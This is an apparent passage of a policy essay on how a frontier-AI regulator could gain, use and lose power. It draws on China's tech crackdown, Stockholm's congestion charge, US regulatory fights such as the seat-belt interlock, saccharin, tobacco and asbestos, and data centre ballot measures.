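Another possibility is to insulate only the testing from politicians and leave the decisions to them. *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one* (Freedman, 2026) proposes that accredited private bodies measure how dangerous models are, while elected officials decide what to do about it. Freedman has a stake in the idea because he runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes such bodies. The majority opinion offers some support for a public version, since Roberts wrote that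 Congress may create independent agencies to assist with its own work. Such an agency could probably test models that developers shared with it and publish the results, but forcing a developer to hand over a model would look much more like executive power.

Published test results would make it harder for a president to invent or deny a danger, but they would not force him to act. Wilf-Townsend favours outside auditors partly because nobody could abruptly dismiss them, but also expects the executive to keep its own national security reviews. An independent assessment of the disputed jailbreak behind the June letter could have shown the public who was right, but the Commerce Department would not have had to wait for it.

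### China: power without independence

China's regulators depend almost entirely on the Communist Party's leaders, yet they have restricted technology companies faster and more severely than most Western governments. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, publicly accused financial regulators of stifling innovation. Ten days later the regulators stopped Ant, the payments company he controlled, from raising about $34 billion in a share sale, two days before trading was due to start.

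In April 2021 China's market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for pressing merchants not to sell on rival sites. The investigation took less than four months, whereas the European Commission took almost seven years to issue its first big fine against Google. In the summer of 2021 the ride-hailing company Didi sold shares in New York. Within a week the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, had opened a security review and ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. It fined the company about $1.2 billion a year later.

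An interviewer in Project Syndicate's *Angela Huyue Zhang Says More* put the loss in companies' market value at more than $1 trillion. Zhang, a law professor who wrote *High Wire* (2024) about these events, said the crackdown had brought few if any benefits. She thought it had strengthened the dominant firms and badly damaged investors' confidence. Her claim about the dominant firms is debatable, since Pinduoduo briefly overtook its older rival Alibaba in market value in late 2023. The leadership may also have got something it wanted. According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, investors moved from consumer services towards technologies that China needs to compete with the United States.

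Zhang argues that enforcement swings between lax and harsh because of how officials respond to their superiors. While the leadership wants growth, officials who move against a successful company risk their careers, so problems accumulate and the leaders are slow to learn of them. Once the leaders become alarmed, agencies compete to show their loyalty, and neither courts nor rival parties restrain them. The agencies go too far, the economy suffers, and the leaders order them to stop. In March 2022, after share prices had collapsed, Vice-Premier Liu He promised to finish the campaign against the big platforms soon.

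Generative AI arrived during the easing that followed. The Cyberspace Administration's draft rules of April 2023 told providers to ensure that training data and model answers were accurate, which no developer could have done. If a model produced forbidden content, the provider had three months to retrain it to prevent a repeat. The final version, which seven agencies issued in July, asked for effective measures to improve accuracy, dropped the three-month deadline and exempted models that companies did not offer to the public. Economic ministries had joined the internet regulator in writing the rules, amid weak growth and fear of falling behind American companies. In The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, the interviewer cites Zhang's view that regulators have been fairly lax about AI to give Chinese firms an advantage over foreign ones.

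Leniency has not extended to every use of AI. China's rules on humanlike AI, such as companion chatbots, took effect on 15 July 2026. A December 2025 draft told providers to watch for emotional dependence and to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use. The *South China Morning Post* reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable users' custom humanlike agents as the deadline approached. The leadership can evidently favour an industry while restricting the uses that worry it, so enforcement does not tighten or loosen for all uses at once.

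China shows that a regulator can gain enormous power without independence, as long as the country's leaders support it. It is weaker evidence of the harm done by a lack of independence, because China also lacks independent courts and competitive elections. Still, the June letter to Anthropic, which officials withdrew within three weeks, followed a similar pattern on a small scale. Developers in either country have reason to watch the leadership's mood as closely as the written rules. If Zhang is right, Chinese regulators will stay lenient towards the most capable models until a visible harm alarms the leadership, and will then restrict them more harshly than the harm warrants.

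## What happens when the public opposes a restriction?

Unlike American officials, Chinese officials can remove a popular product without worrying about the next election. Between 1974 and 1994, the US Congress four times overruled a regulator that had acted within its legal powers, after complaints that it was interfering in people's lives. The regulators had tried to make drivers wear seat belts, ban an artificial sweetener, limit advertising to children and police the claims on vitamin bottles. Companies organised most of the opposition to the advertising and vitamin rules, while drivers and dieters opposed the other two with much less prompting.

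### The seat-belt interlock

The first federal car standards required seat belts in every new car, but according to the National Academies, only 12 to 15% of people wore them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) preferred air bags, which need no effort from the driver. Because air bags were not ready, the agency required an ignition interlock in 1974 models as a stopgap. Sensors detected which front seats were occupied, and the engine would not start until the people in them had buckled up.

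NHTSA had barely tested the seat belt interlock. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) found only one earlier study that the agency had paid for, which used rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 56% of trips with the interlock and on about 50% with only a buzzer, and a third said they would disconnect such a system in their own car. On the road, the interlock at first increased belt use more than it had in the study. In one survey of six urban areas, 59% of drivers in 1974 models, which had the interlock, wore belts, compared with 28% in 1973 models, which had the buzzer. But the belts were uncomfortable, the sensors were unreliable, and many drivers learned to bypass the system.

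Congress reportedly received more letters about the seat belt interlock than about President Nixon's dismissal of the Watergate prosecutor. In October 1974 it prohibited NHTSA from requiring interlocks or any warning buzzer longer than eight seconds, and gave itself 60 days to veto a future air bag standard. In the White House's *Statement by the President* (1974), President Ford called the interlock an "unacceptable governmental intrusion into the life of the individual".

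The carmakers' role is unclear. Mother Jones (1977) reported that Ford had lobbied against air bags, which the interlock postponed, and that some unnamed congressional staff believed Ford then also wrote the amendment against the interlock. Nobody needed to organise this anger, though, because anyone who bought a new car had to deal with the interlock every time they drove.

The eight-second reminder that replaced the seat-belt interlock made little difference in a test with rental cars, where 13.1% of drivers with the reminder wore belts, compared with 12.8% of those without it. Half a century later, after Congress had told it to act, NHTSA issued a rule requiring better warnings (NHTSA, 2025), and it has since delayed the compliance dates (NHTSA, 2026).

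### The saccharin ban

In March 1977 the FDA announced it would ban saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. The agency had little choice, since a 1958 law, the Delaney clause, forbids any food additive that causes cancer in animals, however small the risk to people. The rats had eaten the equivalent of 800 cans of diet soda a day, according to American Heritage's *The FDA Targets Saccharine* (2025). Dieters and diabetics were furious. Time reported that saccharin accounted for two of every three letters and calls to some congressional offices in a single week.

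An FDA official said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Saacharin* that the agency would go ahead with its proposal to restrict saccharin "unless the Congress tells us otherwise". Congress did so in November with the *Saccharin Study and Labeling Act* (1977), which barred the FDA for 18 months from restricting saccharin and required warning labels instead. Congress kept extending the moratorium, and the FDA withdrew its proposal in 1991, according to Food Engineering's *Congress Clears Saccharin*.

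The diet-food industry had its own lobby, the Calorie Control Council, and *The Regulation of Artificial Sweeteners* (Cummings, 1984) attributes the delay in banning saccharin to both public outcry and industry pressure. In 1969 the FDA had banned another sweetener, cyclamate, also because of cancer in animals, and that ban survived. Dieters could switch to saccharin then, but in 1977 they had no substitute left, which may be why the outcry was so large. The public had probably also become more suspicious of regulators by 1977, so the lack of a substitute may not explain the whole difference.

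The public was closer to right about saccharin than about seat belts. Scientists later concluded that the rats' tumours came from a process that does not occur in humans, and Congress dropped the warning label in 2000. Seat belts, however, cut a front-seat occupant's risk of dying in a car crash by about 45%. *Sweets for the Sweet* (2011) describes the saccharin decision as democratic, which is fair, since people were weighing a small risk to themselves against something they valued. But Congress responded to both protests in much the same way, so the strength of public anger is a poor guide to whether a restriction is good.

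### Anger that companies organised

In 1978 the FTC proposed to ban all television advertising aimed at children under eight, on the grounds that they are too young to understand that an advertisement is trying to sell them something. It also proposed to ban advertisements aimed at children under twelve for the sugary foods most likely to rot their teeth. A newspaper editorial said this would make the agency "a great national nanny". Pertschuk (1981), the FTC's chairman at the time, quoted the editorial at the start of *Stoning the National Nanny*, his account of the fight.

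Broadcasters, advertisers, and food and toy companies attacked the FTC's proposed children's advertising rule as a violation of free speech. Congress had to renew the FTC's authorisation, which gave them a convenient opportunity. According to *The FTC in the 1980's*, other businesses with their own complaints, such as the funeral and insurance industries, joined the campaign. The *Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980* stopped the commission from basing such a rule on unfairness, its main legal argument. The act also cut the commission's powers over several other industries and let Congress veto its rules. The FTC abandoned the proposal in 1981.

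There is little sign that ordinary parents were angry about this rule, and two consumer groups had asked for it. The fight better shows how a coalition of companies can use an unpopular image, in this case a nanny, to make its own objections sound like the public's.

Supplement makers went further and recruited their customers. In 1991 the FDA proposed rules on health claims that would have shut out herbs, according to Natural Products Insider. The industry responded with a publicity campaign, including an advertisement in which federal agents arrested the actor Mel Gibson at home for possessing vitamins. *Greg Horn's business of nutrition* (Horn, 2024), an industry insider's memoir, puts the number of letters to Congress at 2.5 million. A lawyer at the consumer group Center for Science in the Public Interest called the claim that the FDA was about to ban vitamins "the big lie of 1993", according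 to Holmes (1994).

The letters came from real people who feared losing supplements they took every day, although the FDA was mainly regulating what companies could claim about them. Congress stopped the rule and left the agency with less power over supplements than it had before the fight. Under the *Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994*, the FDA has to prove that a supplement is unsafe before removing it from sale, whereas a drug company has to prove that its medicine is safe before selling it.

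### How Stockholm came to like a charge

In 2006 Stockholm began charging drivers up to about €2 each time they crossed into or out of the city centre on a weekday. The mayor had promised not to introduce a charge, but the small Green party demanded a trial in return for supporting the national government. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* describes how the resulting row made the charge even less popular. Just before the trial began, only 34% of people said they would probably vote to make it permanent.

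The trial of Stockholm's congestion charge ran from January to July. Traffic across the boundary fell by 22% and almost returned to its old level when the charge stopped, according to TransportXtra's *Introducing road user charging need not be political suicide*. The last poll during the trial put support at 54%, Access Magazine (2016) reports, and that September about 53% of the city's voters chose to keep the charge. About half of the neighbouring municipalities held their own votes, and the charge lost in the combined total. It still returned in August 2007. *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Eliasson, 2014) reports that support eventually rose above two-thirds.

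Jonas Eliasson, a transport researcher who helped design Stockholm's congestion charge, thinks people saw the benefits and found paying less bad than they had feared. He has an interest in this explanation, but evidence from other cities mostly supports it. *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging*, from the clean transport campaign group T&E, points out that opposition in London largely disappeared once the charge there proved effective, while Edinburgh's voters rejected a charge they had never tried. Gothenburg introduced a charge in 2013 and its voters opposed it in a referendum the following year, but the city had much less congestion to relieve.

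People may also simply get used to a restriction. *The unexpected "yes"* (Eliasson and Jonsson, 2011) found that Stockholm's experience fits the idea that road charges become more acceptable as they become familiar. When researchers asked residents why they had changed their minds, more than half said they had not, although the polls showed otherwise. But familiarity cannot be enough by itself, because American drivers lived with the interlock for a year and still wanted to get rid of it.

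| Measure | What users lost | Benefit they could see | Way out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt interlock | Convenience on every trip | None, unless they crashed | Disconnecting it | Congress banned it |
| Saccharin ban | The only low-calorie sweetener | None | No substitute | Congress blocked it |
| Children's advertising rule | Very little | Uncertain and slow | The rule never took effect | Congress cut the FTC's powers |
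| Supplement rules | Less than they feared | More accurate labels | Buying without the health claims | Congress cut the FDA's powers |
| Stockholm charge | Up to about €6 a day | Less traffic within weeks | A trial followed by a vote | Voters kept it |

People are more likely to fight a restriction that burdens them immediately, but Stockholm's drivers also paid from the first day. The clearest difference is that they could see what they were paying for. The trial helped by showing them the benefit twice, first when traffic fell and again when it returned. A trial of the interlock would mostly have shown drivers how annoying it was, since very few of them would have had a serious crash in seven months.

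Regulators can also pursue the same goal without making users do anything. In a 1978 survey, Americans preferred by two to one that the government require automatic crash protection, such as air bags, rather than seat belt use. Buyers pay for an air bag too, but the cost is hidden in the price of the car, as it was for most of the 1966 safety standards.

Five cases cannot establish a rule, especially since four of them are famous because the regulator lost. Restrictions that users quietly accepted, like the cyclamate ban, get less attention.

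### What Americans say about restricting AI

Polls suggest that a regulator would start with public support. In the September 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most people wanted to slow AI down but very few wanted to stop it completely.

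These questions made caution seem to have no downside. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported a December 2025 poll that asked voters to choose between developing AI carefully to manage potential risks and advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten still chose caution. But they disagreed about who should be in charge, with 28% choosing the technology industry, 26% the states, 24% Congress and 11% the president. A regulator therefore cannot assume that people who want restrictions want the regulator to impose them.

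The downside in the Fox question was also for the country rather than for the person answering. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll from October 2026, 57% said AI was bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Someone could easily hold both views, and support limits on AI in general while opposing any limit on the model she uses at work. None of the reported questions tested this. Pollsters could test it by asking people whether they would accept losing their most-used model for three months while engineers fixed a dangerous flaw.

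### How users react to losing a model

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT without warning, and users protested so strongly that it soon restored the old model for paying customers. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026. National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users* reported a petition with more than 20,000 signatures.

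*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), by Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University, analysed 1,482 posts from the protest. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to the model, such as companionship. Other users had built their work around it, and one called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business". Many were angry about losing the choice itself, and one compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent snatching away a child's plate. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes similar grief from Japanese users, including one who had cried all morning. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classed nearly 10% of roughly 57,400 posts as being about users' rights and how AI should be governed.

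People who join a protest are not typical users. OpenAI said that only about 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o by February 2026, according to Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown*. This time the company had given two weeks' notice, and it did not reverse its decision to withdraw the model. But a small group can stay angry for a long time. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reported in October that campaigners were now asking OpenAI to publish the model's weights. If the company agreed, neither OpenAI nor a regulator could fully withdraw GPT-4o again.

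The protests are also imperfect evidence of how people would react to regulation, because users blamed the company. If a regulator had ordered the withdrawal, OpenAI could have told every user whom to complain to. TikTok tried this in March 2024, when its app urged users to call Congress about a bill that would force its sale or ban it. The calls swamped congressional offices, but a House committee approved the bill 50 to 0 the same day. When the app went offline in January 2025, Donald Trump promised a reprieve within a day, and he postponed enforcement once he took office. Trump had his own reasons to like TikTok, so users' anger probably only partly explains his response.

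### Restrictions that users would not feel

Most rules on training would not provoke this kind of anger. Users won't notice if a regulator makes a developer protect its weights from theft or report a large training run. If the regulator requires testing before release, users may get the model later, but few people miss a product they have never used. For the same reason, few people get angry when the FDA delays a good drug.

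A regulator that expects public opposition should try to act before a model is released, when nobody depends on it yet. Suppose 50 million people would use a new model for a year. Users would lose 150 million person-months of access whether the regulator delayed the release by three months or withdrew the model for three months in the middle of the year. But if just 0.1% of users had come to rely heavily on the model before it was withdrawn, 50,000 people would have a strong reason to complain.

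Training rules would still not be easy to pass. Developers would bear the cost, and if Culpepper is right that business does best when few voters are paying attention, a rule that users never notice may get no public support as well as no public opposition.

Rules on how a model behaves would be more noticeable. If a regulator required models to refuse certain requests, for instance, people with innocent reasons for asking would be refused repeatedly. One GPT-4o user complained on Reddit that its successor was patronising and kept trying to calm everything down. Mandatory safeguards could become as irritating as the seat-belt buzzer, especially if they are often wrong about what the user wants.

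A regulator will sometimes have to remove a model that people already use, such as one with the flaw that could help an amateur attack a water utility. The cyclamate case suggests leaving users an alternative, such as the previous version of the model if it lacks the flaw. The regulator could also state in advance what the developer must fix before the model can return. Showing people the benefit, as Stockholm did, would be much harder because the benefit is an attack that never happens. Publishing a full demonstration of the flaw might convince users, but it would also help attackers until the developer fixed the flaw.

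## Does public participation strengthen a regulator?

A regulator could show a dangerous flaw to a few outsiders whom the public trusts instead of publishing it. Outsiders can also take part through written comments, citizens' panels and ballot measures. Any of these might give a regulator information, legitimacy or allies.

Companies know their products well but know less about the people those products could hurt. An engineer at a water utility knows whether staff could run the pumps by hand during an attack, but an AI developer probably doesn't. A developer may also keep quiet about a failed safety test that a former employee could describe.

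Legitimacy matters because voters do not elect the officials who write most rules. *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* (Yackee, 2019) describes public participation as a partial remedy for this. People may also accept a decision they dislike if they think they had a fair hearing. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed Chicago residents for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) and found that their respect for the police and courts depended more on fair treatment than on winning.

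Groups that helped to shape a rule also have a reason to defend it. Yackee notes that they can build coalitions for an agency and draw attention to its budget. They can also lobby Congress, which the FDA could not legally use public money to do in the 1930s. But the supplement makers' customers lobbied just as hard against the FDA in the 1990s, so a mobilised public does not always support the regulator.

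### A third party between regulator and company

In their 1991 article *Tripartism*, the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed giving outside groups formal powers. They argued that a regulator and a company that deal with each other repeatedly can learn to cooperate, but that this also makes it easier for the company to capture the regulator. The usual protections against capture, such as rotating officials or limiting their discretion, also make cooperation harder.

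The book *Responsive Regulation* (1992) proposes adding a public interest group as a third party alongside the regulator and the company. The group would see everything the regulator sees, sit in on negotiations with the company and have the same right as the regulator to take the company to court. Other groups could compete for the seat, so a company that won over one group might soon face another. In *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite argues that without a third party, money will corrupt the relationship between the state and business.

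Suppose a developer would save $40 million if the regulator let it skip a test. If nobody else is watching, the developer only has to persuade the regulator. If three independent groups have the same file and any of them can sue, the developer also has to keep all three quiet. If each group independently has a 50% chance of staying quiet, the chance that all three do is one in eight.

Ayres and Braithwaite accepted some concessions to industry and even concluded that some forms of capture are desirable. For example, a regulator might overlook a late report because the developer has agreed to fix a serious flaw early. A public interest group that took part in the negotiations could distinguish this kind of bargain from a favour to the developer.

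*Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of their work, objects that the proposal underestimates how subtly interest groups exert influence. A public interest group has its own donors and rivals, and it may prefer a public fight to a sensible settlement. *Empowering Stakeholders* concludes that giving such groups a formal role works only under narrow conditions, including that the issue is local and the groups are willing to cooperate. Frontier AI is not a local issue, and the groups that follow it range from those that want safer releases to those that want no releases.

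Sharing everything is also riskier with AI than with most products. If three groups received the instructions for attacking a water utility, each group would be another possible source of a leak. A law could limit access to people with security clearance, but this would exclude many of the groups the public trusts.

### Who gets heard in written comments

The most common way for the public to participate in American regulation is to comment on draft rules, which gives people much less influence than a role in making the decision. A 1946 law normally requires a federal agency to publish a draft rule, invite written comments from anyone and consider them before issuing the final version. The agency does not have to change anything in response, but courts may overturn a rule if the agency ignored serious objections, so companies also use comments to prepare for lawsuits.

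Jason Yackee and Susan Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They compared what commenters wanted with how each rule changed between its draft and final versions. Only comments from businesses helped predict the changes. Businesses had more influence when they submitted a larger share of the comments.

Business groups also seem to have more influence than public interest groups after the comment period closes. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules that the White House budget office reviewed before agencies could issue them. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied the office, but not when only public interest groups did.

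These studies show correlations, and some agencies may already have been leaning towards the businesses' position. Businesses can also influence an agency without capturing it. In a later study of 36 transport rules, Susan Yackee found that business influenced some of them but did not dominate. She thought comments from state and local officials may have helped by giving the agency another source of information.

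Much of wealthy organisations' advantage in rulemaking seems to come from expertise. *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*, a working paper by Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024), analysed 264,709 comments on the rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Wealthier organisations commented more often and agencies were more likely to adopt their wording, but organisations with more members had no such success. Wealth seemed to help mainly by paying for better legal and technical arguments, while campaign donations explained little. If this is right, a legislature that wants a more balanced debate should pay for lawyers and engineers to work for poorer groups.

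But the paper measured success by the text in a rule's preamble, which explains the agency's reasoning and is not binding. Alexander Love's 2026 study of 854 federal rules found that when agencies cited comments, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. Agencies may cite a wealthy company's objection partly to show a court that they considered it.

### Fake comments on net neutrality

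Campaigners sometimes try to make up for weak expertise by submitting large numbers of comments. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its proposal to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. In 2021 New York's attorney general reported that nearly 18 million of those comments were fake.

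Broadband companies had funded a campaign that spent $4.2 million and produced more than 8.5 million of these comments, at about 50 cents each. The campaign hired marketing firms to recruit real supporters with rewards such as gift cards, but most of the firms made up people's consent. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud. On the other side, a 19-year-old student used software to submit more than 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality under made-up names.

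The fake comments probably did not decide the result. The commission voted 3 to 2 for the repeal, along party lines, and maintained that the number of comments on each side did not matter. Ryan Singel, a researcher at Stanford, found that 99.7% of the roughly 800,000 comments that were not form letters or near copies opposed the repeal. The fraud did more damage to legitimacy, because either side could now dismiss the other's supporters as fake.

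*Policy Influence* summarises earlier research which found that agencies gave little weight to form letters. But form letters are getting harder to recognise. In 2019 a Harvard student, Max Weiss, used a language model to write 1,001 different comments on a proposed change to Idaho's health insurance for the poor. They made up more than half of all comments, and people in a test could not tell them from human ones. Weiss then told the government and asked it to remove them. The models of 2026 write far better, so an agency would learn more about what the public thinks from a survey than from comments.

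### Who supplied evidence on AI

Comments can still be useful as a source of evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) examined 40 proposed rules and requests for information on AI from ten US federal agencies. The researchers excluded comments shorter than two pages and copies from mass campaigns, which reduced 13,698 comments to 2,664. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. On a sample labelled by people, the model found between 81% and 90% of the citations, and about four-fifths of what it extracted was correct.

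Businesses submitted more of these comments than any other group, but they cited fewer sources than other organisations. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited more than three times as many legal sources as businesses. Individuals cited the fewest sources of any group.

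Commenters of all types commonly promoted their own research, although Tran and colleagues had expected businesses to do so more than others. Of the 779 commenters, 38 accounted for 55% of all self-citations, and these 38 included civil society groups and universities as well as companies. About 42% of the cited research had not been peer reviewed when the comment was submitted.

This is good evidence that outsiders bring regulators research that businesses leave out. It is weaker evidence about who knows more, because a developer can describe an unpublished test result without citing anything. The study counted websites separately from research, so it may have counted some companies' technical reports as websites. It also did not measure whether officials used any of the evidence. Universities could supply most of the research on AI and still influence the final rules less than businesses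 do, as Yackee and Yackee's results would suggest.

### The Cambridge review board

In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists splice genes from one organism into another. They often used *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and some biologists feared that an altered strain could escape and cause disease. Several of Harvard's own scientists opposed the laboratory. The mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting the university, took up their cause and held crowded public hearings. That July the city council called for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments and later extended it.

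The city manager appointed eight residents to the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. None of them did recombinant DNA research. They included a former mayor who sold heating oil, a nun who worked in a hospital, a structural engineer and a doctor. For about four months they met twice a week, visited laboratories and questioned scientists. They heard about 75 hours of testimony and held a mock trial in which supporters and opponents of the research cross-examined each other.

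In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead with more safeguards than the federal guidelines required, such as checking whether laboratories' bacteria resisted common antibiotics. In February the council passed a city law that adopted most of these recommendations. The law also set up a permanent biohazards committee and banned experiments that needed the highest level of containment. It applied to everyone, including private companies, while the federal guidelines covered only institutions with federal funding.

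The board therefore increased the city's regulatory authority, even though it sided with Harvard on the main question. It also made the decision easier to accept, because neither the scientists nor the mayor had made it alone. The feared epidemics never came, so the extra safeguards may have prevented nothing, but they do not seem to have driven the industry away. Biogen, an early biotechnology company, moved to Cambridge a few years later, and the city became one of the world's main centres for the field, mostly because of its universities.

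The board had months to study one question about one building, which the city plainly had power over. A similar panel would be too slow to decide whether a developer must withdraw a model this week, but it could decide beforehand how serious a flaw must be to justify a withdrawal, a standard that the June letter to Anthropic lacked.

### Citizens' assemblies on AI

A citizens' assembly resembles the Cambridge board, but the organisers choose its members by lottery so that they roughly match the population. Few assemblies on AI have led to a government decision. The clearest case is in Taiwan, where fraudsters were using AI-generated videos of famous people in online advertisements. In March 2024 the digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and chose 447 of the volunteers. They discussed the problem online in groups of about ten. Large majorities wanted platforms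 to verify who was paying for advertisements and to share liability for victims' losses.

In July 2024 Taiwan's parliament passed an anti-fraud law that included both ideas, and the ministry fined Meta under it the following year. Audrey Tang, the minister at the time, credits the assembly with much of this. But Tang's ministry organised the assembly and already wanted to act, and fraud is unpopular with voters, so parliament might have passed a similar law anyway. The assembly may have helped most by showing that the public would not regard identity checks as censorship, the objection platforms were most likely to raise.

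The timing of public participation also affects how much influence it has. Belgium gathered 60 randomly chosen people to discuss AI in early 2024, but European negotiators had already agreed on the text of the AI Act. Outside groups had a better chance to influence the details later, when the EU invited them to help draft its code of practice for AI models.

### What the data centre votes can restrict

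Ballot measures give the public the final decision. On 3 November 2026 voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres, the buildings that house the computers for AI and other online services, and favoured new limits in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) puts the number of restrictive measures at 44. About half were in Ohio.

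| Ohio community | What voters approved | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Trenton | A ban on data centres that use more than 25 megawatts | 80% |
| Urbana | A ban on those that use more than 7.5 megawatts | 77% |
| Granville | A ban on all data centres | 82% |
| Grove City | A citywide vote on each very large development | 54.6% |
| Perry | Noise limits, and a financial guarantee from developers that seek tax breaks | 87% |

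WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports these results. Voters elsewhere also approved temporary halts. Maine's governor had vetoed a statewide halt, and MultiState reports that communities across the country then turned to ballot measures.

More than half of the measures began with citizens rather than officials, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). The article also quotes a campaign group's estimate that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. Even if the true figure is much lower, money achieved far less in these votes than it seems to achieve in written comments. Olson's theory helps explain this, because a good comment takes expertise and many hours, while a voter already at the polling station only has to mark one more box.

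The measures mostly affect future projects. State law often protects developments that already have approval, and existing data centres are expected to become more valuable because they will face less new competition, according to National Law Review. Their owners may therefore come to support the restrictions, as Yandle's bootleggers supported Sunday closing laws that shut their legal competitors. Local limits can also be challenged in court. In Cave City, Kentucky, the council halted data centre projects and the developer sued, according to WVXU's *Data centers loomed large in local elections* (2026). A councillor who had voted for the halt then defeated the mayor, who had opposed it, in an election.

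None of this gives a town power over AI models. Trenton can refuse permission for a building, but it cannot demand a developer's test results or order it to fix a model. People in Trenton can still use a model that can guide an attack on a water utility, because it runs on computers elsewhere. A limit on electricity also applies equally to a dangerous model and a film-streaming service. The developer can build in another town, state or country, and some places will welcome it. WKNO's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026) reports that on 1 December about 65% of voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre project. The company's supporters had promised more than 200 permanent jobs.

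If enough places refused large data centres, computing power would become scarcer and more expensive, which could slow the training of the largest models. The proposed data centre in Cave City would have used 1.2 gigawatts, 48 times Trenton's 25-megawatt limit. A campaign group called Conserve Ohio wants to put the same limit into the state constitution. It had about 150,000 signatures in November and will probably need more than 459,000, according to WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026). Even a national limit, however, would not help anyone judge which models were safe to release.

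The voters were also mostly worried about electricity bills, water and noise, so a regulator of AI models cannot count on their support. One of Conserve Ohio's organisers said he never wanted to see another shovelful of dirt moved for a data centre anywhere in the world. He would have little reason to defend an agency that tests models and then lets developers release them.

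## How do opponents undo a restriction after it is adopted?

A regulator with few defenders can lose a power it has won. Angry drivers and dieters publicly pressured Congress into repealing restrictions. Companies and hostile presidents have also used methods that attract less attention: lawsuits, a fast voting procedure in Congress and control over an agency's budget.

### The tobacco rule

In August 1996 the FDA issued a rule to keep cigarettes and smokeless tobacco away from children. Shops had to check photo identification for every buyer under 27, billboards had to be at least 1,000 feet from schools and playgrounds, and most magazine advertisements had to use black text on white. No statute mentioned FDA control of tobacco. The agency relied on the 1938 drug law, which covers products "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body", and argued that manufacturers designed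 cigarettes to deliver active doses of nicotine.

Tobacco companies, retailers and advertisers sued the FDA, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four in *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation*. The FDA's own findings hurt its case, because the agency had found that tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year, and the 1938 law generally allows only products that are safe for their intended use. The majority reasoned that the FDA would have to ban cigarettes if the law covered them, and that Congress plainly did not want a ban, since it had passed several tobacco laws that assumed cigarettes would stay on sale. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor added that Congress was unlikely to delegate a decision of such "economic and political magnitude" so indirectly.

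Congress gave the FDA explicit power to regulate tobacco in June 2009. By then Philip Morris, the market leader, supported regulation, while its rivals complained that limits on advertising would protect its lead. The FDA reissued its 1996 rule in March 2010, more than thirteen years later. The delay probably did less damage than its length suggests, because states already banned sales to minors, and in 1998 the companies agreed to take down their billboards to settle lawsuits by 46 states. Smoking among high school students fell by nearly half between 1997 and 2009.

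### The asbestos ban

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) act against an "unreasonable risk", but only with the "least burdensome" adequate restriction. In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA issued a rule that would have phased out most uses of asbestos, which causes cancer. Opponents did not dispute that the agency could restrict asbestos, but argued that it had not proved enough to justify the rule.

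Manufacturers challenged the EPA's asbestos ban, and the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals threw out most of it in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The judges held that the EPA should have shown why milder measures, such as warning labels, would not be enough. They also objected that some of the bans would cost $200–300 million to save about seven lives over thirteen years.

Suppose a regulator wants to ban a chemical with ten uses and must first rule out four milder measures for each. It then has to win forty arguments. Even with a 98% chance of winning each one, it would win all forty less than half the time.

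The EPA did not use the act to ban a chemical again until Congress reformed it in 2016, and Rothschild (2024) writes that people long considered the law a "dead letter". The reform removed the "least burdensome" requirement. In March 2024, 35 years after its first attempt, the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still used. By then the country used very little asbestos, largely because companies feared lawsuits from sick workers.

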